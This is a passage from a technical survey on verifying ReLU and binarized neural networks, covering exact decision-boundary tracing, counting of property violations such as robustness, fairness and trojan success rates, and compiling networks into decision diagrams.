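2. If some neuron's sum is positive at one corner of a polygon and negative at another, the neuron switches inside that polygon. Its switching line crosses exactly two sides. On a side where the sum goes from s to t, the crossing is a fraction s/(s − t) of the way along.
3. Cut the polygon in two along the line between the crossings. Repeat until no neuron of this layer switches inside any polygon, then go on to the next layer.
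4. After the last layer the network is affine on each polygon, so the boundary there follows from linear equations.

SyReNN is fast mostly because it stores corners instead of inequalities. Checking whether a set of inequalities defines a non-empty region requires solving a linear program with thousands of variables. In a test by Sotoudeh and colleagues, Gurobi took over 0.3 seconds to identify one region of an ACAS Xu network this way, while SyReNN found more than 30,000 regions in about 0.1 seconds. SyReNN uses floating-point arithmetic, so its corners can be very slightly out of place. Rational arithmetic would remove this error but be slower.

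### Maps of a collision-avoidance network

The ACAS Xu networks advise an aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or report that it is clear of conflict. Sotoudeh and Thakur fixed the speeds of both aircraft and the other aircraft's heading, and varied only the other aircraft's position. The exact boundaries on this two-dimensional slice of the five-dimensional input space form a map of the advice for every position. They drew eight such maps, each with 30,769 to 38,965 linear regions.

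The researchers compared their method with DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method. DeepPoly could not determine the network's advice anywhere when applied to a whole slice, so they divided the slice into small squares and ran it on each one. The later SyReNN study repeated the comparison with faster code.

| Method | Squares per slice | Time in 2019 | Time with SyReNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tracing | – | 10.2–13.0 s | 0.09–0.12 s |
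| DeepPoly | 625 | 8.2–9.8 s | 24.9–27.8 s |
| DeepPoly | 3,025 | 39.0–46.7 s | 118.3–132.4 s |
| DeepPoly | 10,000 | 127.5–152.5 s | 389.7–436.9 s |

The two studies used different machines, so only times in the same column are comparable. DeepPoly left most of the interesting part of the map blank with 625 squares, and gave a recognisable but still imprecise picture with 10,000. The comparison somewhat favours exact tracing, since DeepPoly's designers built it to answer yes/no questions about small regions with many inputs, as Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge.

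The maps show some odd advice. In one band of positions where the other aircraft is behind and to the left, the network recommends a weak left turn, towards that aircraft. There are also small pockets of "strong left" and "strong right" inside areas of weaker advice. A grid of test points could miss these pockets, because nobody knows in advance how fine the grid must be.

Slices through image space work the same way. Sotoudeh and colleagues took the triangle whose corners are three handwritten fives and mapped where the label inside it stops being "5". Of their digit classifiers, one with 3,000 neurons had the most regions on such a triangle, 665,990, and SyReNN found them in 3.7 seconds on a GPU. A 1,810-neuron network for CIFAR-10 photographs had 1.5 million regions on its slice, which took 4.7 seconds to find. A slice can also be a line. If we blend an image with a fixed layer of fog,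 the images from no fog to full fog form a line segment, and exact tracing finds every fog level at which the label changes.

### Mapping a whole domain

With few inputs, a program can map the full domain instead of a slice. Region marching starts in one linear region and moves to its neighbours. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a version that treats each layer's regions as containers for the next layer's:

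1. Find a starting region from a sample point.
2. List the region's flat sides. Each one belongs to the domain, to the containing region or to a neuron of the current layer.
3. For each side that belongs to a neuron, flip that neuron's state. If the resulting activation pattern is new, solve a small linear program for the largest ball that fits inside the new region.
4. If the ball has a radius of practically zero, no such region exists. Otherwise, add the region to the queue and return to step 2.
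5. Search each finished region separately for the regions of the next layer. Different processor cores can do this at the same time, because regions inside different containers never overlap.

In Example 2, a march that starts in the region with both neurons on crosses x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 into the two neighbouring regions. From either of them it reaches the region with both neurons off. We could trace only the boundary by crossing just the sides that a boundary piece touches. The march would then never enter the region with both neurons off, but in a larger network it would also miss any part of the boundary that isn't connected to the part it follows.

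Hyperlyve enumerates all regions because it is designed to check Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function decreases along every path a control system can take, which proves that the system settles at a resting point. Once the regions are known, finding a decision boundary also requires only one linear equation per region and pair of labels. Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with two earlier tools, RPM and Relucent, on a 64-core processor with a one-hour limit.

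| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 s | 36.5 s | 4.6 s |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 97.2 s | 71.5 s | 5.2 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 s | 1,212.3 s | 8.0 s |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 77.6 s |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 940.2 s |

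The headline 150-fold speed-up is over Relucent on ACAS Xu. The speed-up over RPM on the same network is 44-fold, and on three small networks one of the competing methods was slightly faster. Each region count applies only to the domain used for that network, so the ACAS Xu count is not comparable with the counts for the two-dimensional maps.

Listing the regions first can be faster than giving a verifier the whole problem. On Lyapunov functions represented by networks with 24 hidden neurons, seven to ten inputs and fewer than 200 regions each, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck timed out after an hour, while Hyperlyve finished in about three seconds. On another system, with three inputs, Vibecheck was faster.

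Berzins's edge subdivision method, which suits GPUs, stores only corners and edges. On Example 2 it begins with the four corners and four sides of the square. The line x1 = 0 cuts two sides, and the line x2 = 0 then cuts three edges, making nine corners. The last step treats f like one more neuron. f has opposite signs at the two ends of each of four edges, and interpolation puts the crossings at (1, −2), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, 1), which are the end points of the three boundary pieces. SplineCam, a tool for two-dimensional slices, adds all the switching lines of a layer to a polygon at once, treats the crossings as a graph, and finds the new polygons as loops in that graph.

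A program that stores corners also has to work out which ones to join. Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, showed that it is enough to record whether each neuron's sum is positive, negative or zero at each corner. In Example 2, any two of the four crossings belong to the same boundary piece if no neuron is positive at one and negative at the other. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) pass this test, but (1, −2) and (0, 1) fail it because the second neuron's sum is −2 at the first point and 1 at the second. The zeros are necessary because, as Masden proved, two networks can have the same set of activation patterns and still have decision boundaries that connect differently.

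### Counting pieces and components

Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, count the pieces without visiting regions one at a time. Their method comes from tropical geometry, which studies functions built from maxima and sums. Every ReLU network is the difference between two functions F and G, each the maximum of several affine functions, and the boundary is where F = G. For Example 2 we can take

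F = max(0, x1, x2, x1 + x2) and G = 1.

Combining all five functions gives one maximum, max(0, x1, x2, x1 + x2, 1). A boundary piece occurs where a function from F and a function from G tie for the highest value. The constant 1 ties with x1, with x2 and with x1 + x2, which gives the three pieces. Since 1 is always greater than 0, the region with both neurons off contributes none. The algorithm finds these ties by turning each affine function into a point, with its coefficients as coordinates, and computing the upper surface of the convex hull of the points. Edges of that surface joining a point from F to a point from G correspond to boundary pieces.

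Piwek and colleagues used the count to study training on two artificial tasks with two inputs each. The number of boundary pieces typically rose, fell and then levelled off. The total number of linear regions followed a similar course but peaked earlier, so the complexity of the boundary doesn't simply mirror that of the whole function. They also compared ordinary training with two methods meant to improve robustness: adding random noise to the inputs, and adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes. In the harder task, a network with two hidden layers of 30 neurons had to separate two interleaved spirals, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

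| Training | Boundary pieces | All regions | Accuracy | Robustness to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 377 | 1,915 | 93.60% | 94.3% |
| With noise | 272 | 1,493 | 99.15% | 98.1% |
| Adversarial | 259 | 1,241 | 99.35% | 98.9% |

Piwek and colleagues report a negative correlation between the number of pieces in the boundary and robustness. The evidence is thin, as it comes from three training methods on two toy problems. On the easier problem, the average counts were 43, 41 and 36, with a spread of three to five pieces between runs. On the spirals, ordinary training sometimes failed to learn the shape at all, so some of the extra pieces may reflect errors. The count also gives a tiny kink the same weight as a long straight stretch, as Piwek and colleagues acknowledge.

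Another way to measure a decision boundary is to count its connected components, the separate parts that make it up. The boundary in Example 2 has one. A closed loop elsewhere in the plane would add a second, enclosing a region of one label within the other. Masden computed exact component counts for untrained networks with random weights and two to four inputs. Closed components were rare. About 8% of the networks with two inputs and one hidden layer had any. With one hidden layer, no network had more than three components that run off to infinity. With two hidden layers, the maximum was 5, 7 and 12 for two, three and four inputs, although a single component was still the most common result. Depth therefore seems to allow more complicated boundaries, but results for random weights don't show what boundaries trained networks have.

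### Why tracing needs few dimensions

The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Extending Example 2 to d inputs gives f(x) = ReLU(x1) + … + ReLU(xd) − 1. Each nonempty set of active neurons gives its own boundary piece, so there are 2^d − 1 pieces, which is three for two inputs and 1,048,575 for twenty. Trained networks may have far fewer pieces, but even counting the regions is hard in theory.

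Each region also becomes harder to store in higher dimensions. A polygon's corners, listed in order, determine its sides, but for a higher-dimensional region a program has to keep track of faces of every dimension. Sotoudeh and colleagues abandoned a general version of SyReNN because this took too much work. The number of corners also soon becomes unmanageable. The box of all possible digit images with 784 grey values has 2^784 corners, about 10^236, before any neuron divides it. Region marching can avoid corners by using linear programs, but it still has to visit every region.

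For images, this limits tracing to slices, and even an exact picture of a slice can mislead. The distance to the boundary within a slice can be longer than the true distance. On the line x2 = 0 in Example 2, the boundary is at distance 1 from the origin, but the nearest boundary point in the square, (0.5, 0.5), is only about 0.71 away. Areas that look separate in a slice may also be connected outside it. The segment traced earlier has two positive stretches separated by a negative one, although all the positive points in the square form one connected area around the corner (2, 2).

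A slice can also miss some behaviour entirely. Sotoudeh and Thakur used one of their maps to repair an ACAS Xu network, changing a few weights so that the boundary between "strong left" and "strong right" became symmetrical. The repair also improved a second map, on which both aircraft flew 50 km/h faster. But on the second map it also created a small area of "strong right" in the middle of what had been "weak left", and the map used for the repair did not show this change.

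In a slice through three images of handwritten fives, most points inside the triangle they form are overlays of the three drawings. An overlay need not look like a five, so a different label there isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Probing the boundary in high dimensions

A study from November 2026 gives up exactness in order to look at more than two dimensions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, argue that two-dimensional slices, including SplineCam's, leave open how many directions from an image lead quickly to a change of label. They examined 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, on residual networks with ordinary and with adversarial training. For each image they proceeded as follows:

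1. An optimiser looks for the shortest change to the image that alters its label.
2. It then looks for the shortest such change at right angles to all those found so far, and repeats this for about 50 directions.
3. For the space spanned by the first few directions, and then by more and more of them, the program draws 100 random directions and locates the boundary along each one by binary search.

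The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as directions were added, and most of the growth came with the first few. For the ordinarily trained networks, the changes to the images were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. Images that fool a classifier therefore fill large connected areas close to ordinary photographs, rather than the isolated points or narrow spikes that some earlier explanations had suggested. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy did.

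Each distance is an upper bound, because the optimiser may have missed a shorter change, and Paiton and colleagues call finding the exact distance infeasible for deep networks. These bounds show that the boundary is close in many directions, but they are weaker evidence that adversarial training moves it farther away, because the search may work less well on adversarially trained networks.

The random directions also leave gaps, because one hundred directions cover a 50-dimensional space very sparsely, and the full input space has 3,072 dimensions. Many searches reached the limits of valid pixel values before finding a boundary, and Paiton and colleagues left these out. For the ordinarily trained network, the reported distances therefore cover as little as 40% of the directions in some spaces, and the boundary may be far away in the omitted directions. Binary search can also miss a change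 of label that reverses further along. On the segment from (−2, 2) to (2, −1) in Example 2, both ends are positive, so a search that compares only the ends would find no boundary, although exact tracing finds two crossings.

The curvature results don't carry over directly to ReLU networks, whose decision boundaries consist of flat pieces and bend only where those pieces meet. Paiton and colleagues leave these networks to future work. The natural counterpart to curvature would be the number of pieces and the angles between neighbouring ones, but exact methods can compute these only on slices of the input space or for networks with few inputs.

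## Model counting: how many inputs have a property

Model counting measures how many inputs have a given property, such as lying on a particular side of the decision boundary, where a classifier's label changes. The name comes from logic, where a model of a formula is an assignment that makes the formula true.

For Boolean inputs, and for quantised inputs, which take a limited set of values, the answer is a whole number. The neuron in Example 1 fires on four of its eight Boolean inputs. For real-valued inputs we measure volume, or area if there are two inputs. In Example 2, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1 is defined on a square of area 16, and we can add up the area where f is positive, region by region.

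| Neurons that are on | Positive part | Area |
|---|---|---|
| first only | x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≤ 0 | 2 |
| second only | x2 ≥ 1, x1 ≤ 0 | 2 |
| both | a 2 × 2 square without the triangle where x1 + x2 < 1 | 3.5 |
| neither | none | 0 |

The positive part has area 7.5, or 46.9% of the square. If the property is a violation of a requirement, this share is the violation rate.

Counting also measures how much two networks disagree, which a single counterexample to equivalence cannot do. The altered neuron with weight 2 disagrees with the original on one input in eight. The networks f and f + 0.1 give different labels where −0.1 ≤ f < 0, a strip of area 0.495, or 3.1% of the square.

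### Why count violations at all?

In the usual form of verification, one counterexample ends the search. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, argue that for neural networks this is often the wrong place to stop. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Training is a random process, and designers usually claim only that a network behaves as intended with high probability.
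2. Inputs that fool a network are a normal consequence of statistical error, so we should expect a trained network to have some.
3. Finding one therefore tells us little, and it doesn't help us choose between two networks that both have one.
4. The number of such inputs does help, because it shows whether violations are common enough to matter.

*Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020), a survey of model counting, likewise says that a few counterexamples seem acceptable in a neural network, though not in conventional software.

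In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues compared two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 voice measurements. They took one patient's data and let two of the measurements vary over 33 values each, which gives 1,089 inputs. Network A misclassified 12 of these inputs and network B misclassified 273, but a yes/no verifier would have classified both as non-robust because each got at least one input wrong.

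The second step is less certain because it depends on the domain. In the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN proved more than half of the properties, which means that many queries on small domains have no counterexample. For those queries, asking whether a counterexample exists is informative, and the count is zero.

The fourth step fails when somebody is looking for violations. Suppose a network for 100-pixel black-and-white images contains a hidden trigger that works on exactly one image. The violation rate is 1 in 2^100, but an attacker who knows the image can use it every time. A low rate also gives little assurance if the system keeps returning to the same conditions. A collision-avoidance network might give bad advice in 0.15% of possible situations, and those situations might lie on a busy approach to an airport. A rate is most useful for comparing imperfect networks whose inputs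 nobody chooses maliciously. Where one failure is unacceptable, an existence query is enough to check that there are no violations.

### Exact counts

A SAT solver can stop at the first solution, but a #SAT solver has to count them all, which it does by splitting on variables and adding up the cases. In Example 1, when C is 0 the neuron fires if A or B is 1, which gives three inputs. When C is 1 it fires only if A and B are both 1, which gives one more. The solver saves time by counting whole groups of inputs at once and by reusing the counts of subproblems that recur.

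QuantifyML, a tool from 2021, applies this idea to several kinds of model. It translates a trained model into a C program, uses a model checker to turn the program into clauses, and passes them to a model counter. If we can also write the correct labels as a formula, the count gives the model's accuracy over the whole domain instead of on a test set. We can measure accuracy this way only on artificial tasks, since we have no formula for the correct labels of photographs.

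VerQ2, the tool of Downing and colleagues, counts for quantised networks, which store every value as a fixed-point number with few digits. Moving the binary point turns these into whole numbers: with four fractional bits, 2.75 becomes 44. VerQ2 then follows every possible path through the network. Each hidden neuron has three cases:

- Its sum is at most 0, and it outputs 0.
- Its sum is too large for the number format, and it outputs the largest number available.
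- Its sum lies between these limits, and it outputs the rounded sum.

Z3, an SMT solver, discards paths that no input can follow. For each remaining path, a tool that counts whole-number solutions to inequalities finds how many inputs follow the path and keep the correct label. The sum over all paths is the exact count for the network as it runs on the device, including rounding. With only 1,089 inputs, running the network on each one would give the same answer, so the method is worth the effort only on larger regions.

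The Parkinson's comparison also shows how much a count depends on the region. Network A was much better than network B around the one patient but worse overall across 11 regions, where it kept the correct label on 90.4% of inputs on average, compared with 95.4% for B. In its worst region, A kept the correct label on only 42.7% of inputs, while B never fell below 74.9%.

### Approximate counting with random parity constraints

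Exact counting soon becomes too slow, but an approximate count can still come with a guarantee. The most successful method for Boolean formulas uses random parity constraints. Each constraint requires a randomly chosen set of input bits to contain an odd number of 1s, or an even number. Half of all inputs satisfy it, and on average half of the solutions do too, however they are arranged.

The firing inputs in Example 1 are 010, 100, 110 and 111. If we require an odd number of 1s among A and B, two of them remain, and doubling gives the correct count of four. If the constraint happens to pick only B, three remain and the estimate is six. With so few solutions the estimate is rough. The full method works with more solutions and repeats the procedure:

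1. Add m random parity constraints. Together they divide the inputs into 2^m cells and select one of them.
2. Use a SAT solver to list the solutions in that cell one at a time, excluding each solution once found.
3. If the cell contains too many to list, add more constraints.
4. Multiply the number of solutions in the cell by 2^m.
5. Repeat with new random constraints and take the median.

If 40 constraints leave 50 solutions, for example, the solver lists only those 50, and the estimated total is 50 × 2^40, or about 5.5 × 10^13.

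Given parameters ε and δ, the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. The error is relative to the count, so the guarantee also covers very rare properties, for which random sampling would need an impractical number of samples. If the true count is zero, the estimate is always zero.

### What NPAQ found

Baluta and colleagues built NPAQ, a tool that applies this method to binarized networks. It converts neurons into cardinality constraints and then into clauses, much as Narodytska and colleagues' encoding does. The clauses contain extra variables, and if one of these can be either 0 or 1 for the same input, the formula has two solutions instead of one. This makes the count wrong, though it doesn't affect the answer to a yes/no query.

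NPAQ therefore counts only the distinct settings of the original variables. This count is correct if every solution of the original problem extends to a solution of the clauses, and every solution of the clauses, with the extra variables removed, solves the original problem. Baluta and colleagues call an encoding that meets both conditions equi-witnessable. They proved that joining two of these encodings with "and" preserves the property, so NPAQ can encode a network one neuron at a time.

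The tests used 1,056 formulas built from 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. The largest formula had about 3.5 million variables. Encoding took at most a minute, and NPAQ solved 97.1% of the formulas within 24 hours each. With the default settings of ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the estimate for a true count of 1,000 lies between 556 and 1,800 with a probability of at least 80%.

For robustness, the team used handwritten digits reduced to 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels. They took 30 test images and counted the altered versions that get a different label.

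| Neurons per hidden layer | Test accuracy | Label changes, up to 2 flips | Label changes, exactly 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.10% | 22.27% |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.63% | 27.91% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.25% | 24.04% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.15% | 38.70% |

The most accurate network was the least robust to five flips, although NPAQ timed out on 17 of its 30 images. Baluta and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist altered images. In 11 of 16 cases, the specially trained network mislabeled more altered images than the ordinary one.

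The guarantee alone doesn't support such close rankings. Each estimate may be off by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, so two estimates are safely in the right order only if they differ by a factor of more than 3.24, and all the differences here are smaller. This application also didn't need approximate counting. An image with 100 pixels has 5,051 versions with up to two flips and about 75 million with exactly five, few enough to run a small network on all of them.

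The other two applications had far too many inputs for that. One concerned trojan attacks, in which an attacker trains a network to give a chosen label whenever an image contains a certain pattern. There were 2^96 possible images with the pattern. Attackers usually measure success on test images with the pattern added, but the success rate on those can differ greatly from the rate on all possible images with the pattern. One network gave the attacker's label to 77.70% of the test images but to only 0.19% of all possible images with the pattern.

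To measure fairness, NPAQ counted how often a network's prediction of high or low income changes when only one sensitive feature changes. The networks were trained on the same US census records, encoded as 66 binary features. In the network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income for 9.13% of inputs and lowered it for 2.07%. In the largest network, the same change lowered the predicted income more often than it raised it (10.19% of inputs compared with 5.84%).

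These results also allow a rough check of NPAQ's accuracy. For each network and feature, NPAQ separately estimated the shares of inputs whose prediction rises, falls and stays the same, which should add up to 100%. The twelve totals range from 98.4% to 103.1%. The actual errors appear much smaller than the guarantee allows, which makes the close rankings more believable.

### Counting with an ordinary verifier

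NPAQ needs a binarized network, and binarizing an ordinary network can change which inputs violate a property. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) counts violations in ordinary networks by calling a yes/no verifier repeatedly. For a given box of inputs, the verifier checks whether any input violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If no input violates the property, the box adds nothing to the count. If no input satisfies it, the whole box counts as violating. If the box contains both kinds of input, the program cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each part.

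We can apply the procedure to Example 2 by counting positive inputs and ignoring edges, which have no area. Cutting along x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, then along x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 where needed, settles everything except the unit square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The settled boxes contain a positive area of 7, so the total is between 7 and 8. Cutting the unit square into quarters settles two of them and narrows the range to 7.25–7.75. The next round narrows it to 7.375–7.625. Each further round halves the range but never reduces it to a single value, because the boundary is diagonal and always passes through some boxes.

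Marzari and colleagues avoid this endless splitting by rounding the inputs to a fixed number of decimals, so that a box eventually shrinks to a single point. In their small example, with two inputs rounded to two decimals, 8,951 of 10,201 points violate the property. For networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, the exact count took more than three hours. With five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

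Their approximate method, CountingProVe, works on a small part of the domain and scales up the result:

1. Sample some violating inputs and cut the box at their median along one dimension, so that each side has about half of them.
2. Flip a coin to choose a side, and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count.
4. Multiply that count by 2 for every cut, then lower the result slightly for safety.
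5. Do all of this 350 times and keep the lowest result.

The lowest result is very probably below the true count. Each violating input survives s cuts with probability 1/2^s, so multiplying the number of survivors by 2^s gives an estimate that is correct on average. Step 4 then reduces this estimate by about 1.4%, and by Markov's inequality a single run overestimates the count with probability at most 98.6%. The lowest result is too high only if all 350 runs overestimate the count, which happens with probability at most 0.986^350, or about 0.8%. Badly placed cuts make the bound looser, but the guarantee still holds. Applying the same method to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound on the violations. Each bound is correct with probability above 99%, and both are correct with probability at least 98.4%.

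For an ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe found a violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22% in four hours. It took five hours on networks with ten inputs and 64 hidden neurons.

### Bounds that are certain

At every stage of the worked example, the true answer is certain to lie within the range, from 7–8 down to 7.375–7.625. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses this to build a method that can stop at any time and still give valid bounds. Its tool, PV, replaces the two verifier calls with fast bound propagation and always picks the undecided boxes with the highest probability next. It adds the probability of each box that has the property to the lower bound, and subtracts the probability of each box that lacks it from the upper bound.

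The table shows the violation rates of three ACAS Xu networks for the earlier property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory. The exact values come from ProVe_SLR, a counter that ran on different hardware.

| Network | Exact value | Time for exact value | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.00–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% |
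| 5,8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% |

Box methods can also return the boxes themselves, which show engineers where a network is safe. A controller could check each input against the list and override the network when the input lies in a violating box. ε-ProVe, a later tool from largely the same team as CountingProVe, enumerates safe regions but accepts a small probability of error to save time. On network 4,3, it gave an upper bound of 3.61% with 99.9% confidence after 65 seconds. By then, PV already had a tighter bound that was certain. However, PV was both faster and tighter in only 13 of 36 comparisons.

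PV can also combine several probabilities. Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, typically requires the share of disadvantaged applicants who get a "yes" to be at least 0.8 times the share of advantaged applicants who do. If PV proves that the first share is at least 0.30 and the second at most 0.36, their ratio is at least 0.83, so the requirement is met even though neither share is known exactly.

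The number of boxes still grows quickly with the number of inputs. On a benchmark based on US census data, using networks with only ten neurons, PV checked demographic parity for up to seven input variables in under 30 minutes but needed more than an hour for eight.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to place the cuts better by sampling inputs near the decision boundary and fitting a regression tree to the network's outputs. The tree's branches divide the input space into boxes that tend to follow the boundary, and a verifier checks each box. Sampling affects only where the cuts go, so the final bounds are still certain. For one ACAS Xu network with normally distributed inputs, the method showed in 47 seconds that the probability of safe output is at least 98.47%. ProbStar, an earlier tool, needed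 316 seconds for a lower bound of 93.37%.

On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap between the bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points across four cases. Li and colleagues report large gains over branch and bound, but they compared their method with a version that always cuts the longest side of a box. PV normally uses a better rule, so the comparison doesn't show which method performs better.

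### Preimages and splitting on neurons

Boxes fit a slanted boundary badly, so an alternative is to use linear inequalities to describe the preimage (the set of all inputs that produce a given output). Wherever a linear lower bound on f from the robustness methods is at least 0, f must be too, so those inputs belong to the preimage of the positive label. Together they form an under-approximation, which may leave out some of the preimage but never includes an input outside it.

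ReLU(x) is at least x and at least 0, which gives three useful lower bounds on f in Example 2. The bound x1 + x2 − 1 certifies a triangle of area 4.5. The bounds x1 − 1 and x2 − 1 each certify a strip of area 4. Together, these overlapping shapes cover exactly the region where f is positive, which has area 7.5. In most networks, the verifier would first have to split the problem into cases to get this close.

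*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) uses linear bounds in this way to calculate probabilities, but splits on neurons instead of cutting boxes. Each case fixes some neurons as on or off. The program computes linear lower and upper bounds on the output and on the fixed neurons' sums, then finds the probability that a random input satisfies the resulting inequalities. Adding up the cases gives lower and upper bounds on the overall probability. Once every neuron is fixed, the two bounds are equal.

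The main experiments add Gaussian noise to an input and test whether the network still gives the required output with at least 95% probability. The table gives the share of queries each tool decided within two minutes. For BaB-prob, it gives the result for the better of two splitting rules.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 41.5% | 99.8% |
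| CORA (small images) | 784 or 3,072 | 17.2% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 7.0% | 57.0% |

Although cutting boxes works better with five inputs, splitting on neurons works far better with many. It extends probabilistic verification to image classifiers, at least for small amounts of noise. But on CIFAR-100, most of the success comes from the linear bounds. PROVEN, an older method that uses these bounds without splitting, decided 49% of the queries in a fraction of a second each.

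BaB-prob's verdicts are also not fully certain. Calculating the probability that a set of linear inequalities holds is slow with thousands of inputs, so the program estimates it by sampling. Wang and Tsiotras prove their method sound and complete when these probabilities are exact, but the reported verdicts rely on estimates and have a confidence level above 99.99% for nearly all problems.

### Which inputs should count

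A plain count gives every input the same weight. This is a serious problem for images, because nearly all pixel patterns look like static. The trojan attack, for example, almost always failed across all possible images with the attacker's pattern. But an attacker would add the pattern to a real digit, and the attack usually succeeded on those images, so anyone relying on the count would have wrongly judged the network harmless.

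One response is to count only within a neighbourhood of a real input, as in the robustness experiments. The images then at least resemble digits, but most of them have the maximum number of flipped pixels. Of all the versions of a 100-pixel image with up to five flips, 95% have exactly five. Images with one or two flips therefore have almost no effect on the total count, which is a reason to report each number of flips separately.

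Weighted counting deals with the objection more directly. It weights each input by its probability and adds up the weights of the inputs that have the property. Suppose that in Example 1 the three inputs are independent, and A is 1 in 90% of cases, B in 50% and C in 10%. The neuron fires 90% of the time, although it fires on only half of the possible inputs. Baluta and colleagues leave weighted counting to future work, but PV supports many kinds of distribution. For the census benchmark, Boetius and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, a model of how features such as age, education and working hours depend on one another. Implausible combinations of features then have little influence on the result.

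Nobody has a comparable formula for the probability of a photograph. A generative model that turns random codes into realistic images could be used instead, as in the competition benchmark with slanted digits. If the codes are Gaussian, the generator and classifier together form a larger network with Gaussian inputs, and a probabilistic verifier could in principle bound how often the classifier fails. However, the larger network would be harder to verify, and images that the generator never produces would have no weight.

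With any of these weightings, the bounds are relevant only to the extent that the distribution matches the inputs the network receives in use. Violations are often rare, so the result can depend on the probabilities of unusual inputs, which are the hardest to estimate from data. The distribution can also change after the proof. A lender might prove that its network satisfies demographic parity for last year's applicants, then advertise in a new region and attract applicants for whom the ratio falls below 0.8.

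## Compiling a network into a circuit that answers many queries

A solver usually starts from scratch on each new query, even when the network is the same. Compilation translates the network once into a Boolean circuit that gives the same outputs and has a structure that makes later queries fast. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) reviews the theory of these tractable circuits. The approach suits binary networks, since they compute Boolean functions.

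### Decision diagrams

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a flow chart in which each node tests one input, every path tests the inputs in the same order, and each path ends in an output of 0 or 1. The neuron in Example 1 fires when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true. With the order A, B, C, its diagram has four nodes.

| Node | Input tested | If the input is 0 | If the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
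| 1 | A | go to node 2 | go to node 3 |
| 2 | B | output 0 | go to node 4 |
| 3 | B | go to node 4 | output 1 |
| 4 | C | output 1 | output 0 |

Two paths lead to node 4, because the neuron's output depends only on C when exactly one of A and B is 1. An OBDD saves space by merging nodes that compute the same function and leaving out tests that don't affect the output.

After all such simplifications, each function has exactly one OBDD for a given order, as Randal Bryant showed in 1986. Two networks are therefore functionally equivalent exactly when their diagrams, built with the same order, are identical. The diagram for the rounded neuron A + B − C ≥ 1 has the same four nodes as the diagram for the original. The diagram for the altered neuron, in which A has weight 2, has only three, because that neuron fires whenever A is 1. Combining the original and altered diagrams under the condition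 that exactly one neuron fires gives a diagram with a single path to output 1, at A = 1, B = 0, C = 1.

Computing an instance's robustness becomes a shortest-path problem. Each branch has length 0 if it matches the instance's value for that variable and 1 if it doesn't. For A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the shortest path to output 0 has length 2, so at least two inputs must be flipped to stop the neuron from firing.

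The order of the tests can greatly affect the diagram's size. Suppose a network has 20 pairs of inputs, a hidden neuron for each pair that fires when both inputs are 1, and an output neuron that fires when any hidden neuron does. If the diagram tests the pairs one after another, it has 40 nodes. If it tests the first input of every pair before any of the second inputs, it needs more than two million nodes to keep track of which first inputs were 1. Finding the best order is NP-hard.

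### Properties that make queries cheap

We can also write an OBDD as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates, with negation only at the inputs. For Example 1 this gives

(A ∧ (B ∨ (¬B ∧ ¬C))) ∨ (¬A ∧ B ∧ ¬C).

A circuit is decomposable if the parts joined by each "and" have no inputs in common. An "and" can then be true exactly when each of its parts can be true, so one pass through the circuit answers an existence query. A ∧ ¬A isn't decomposable because both parts use A, and it can never be true even though each part can be true separately.

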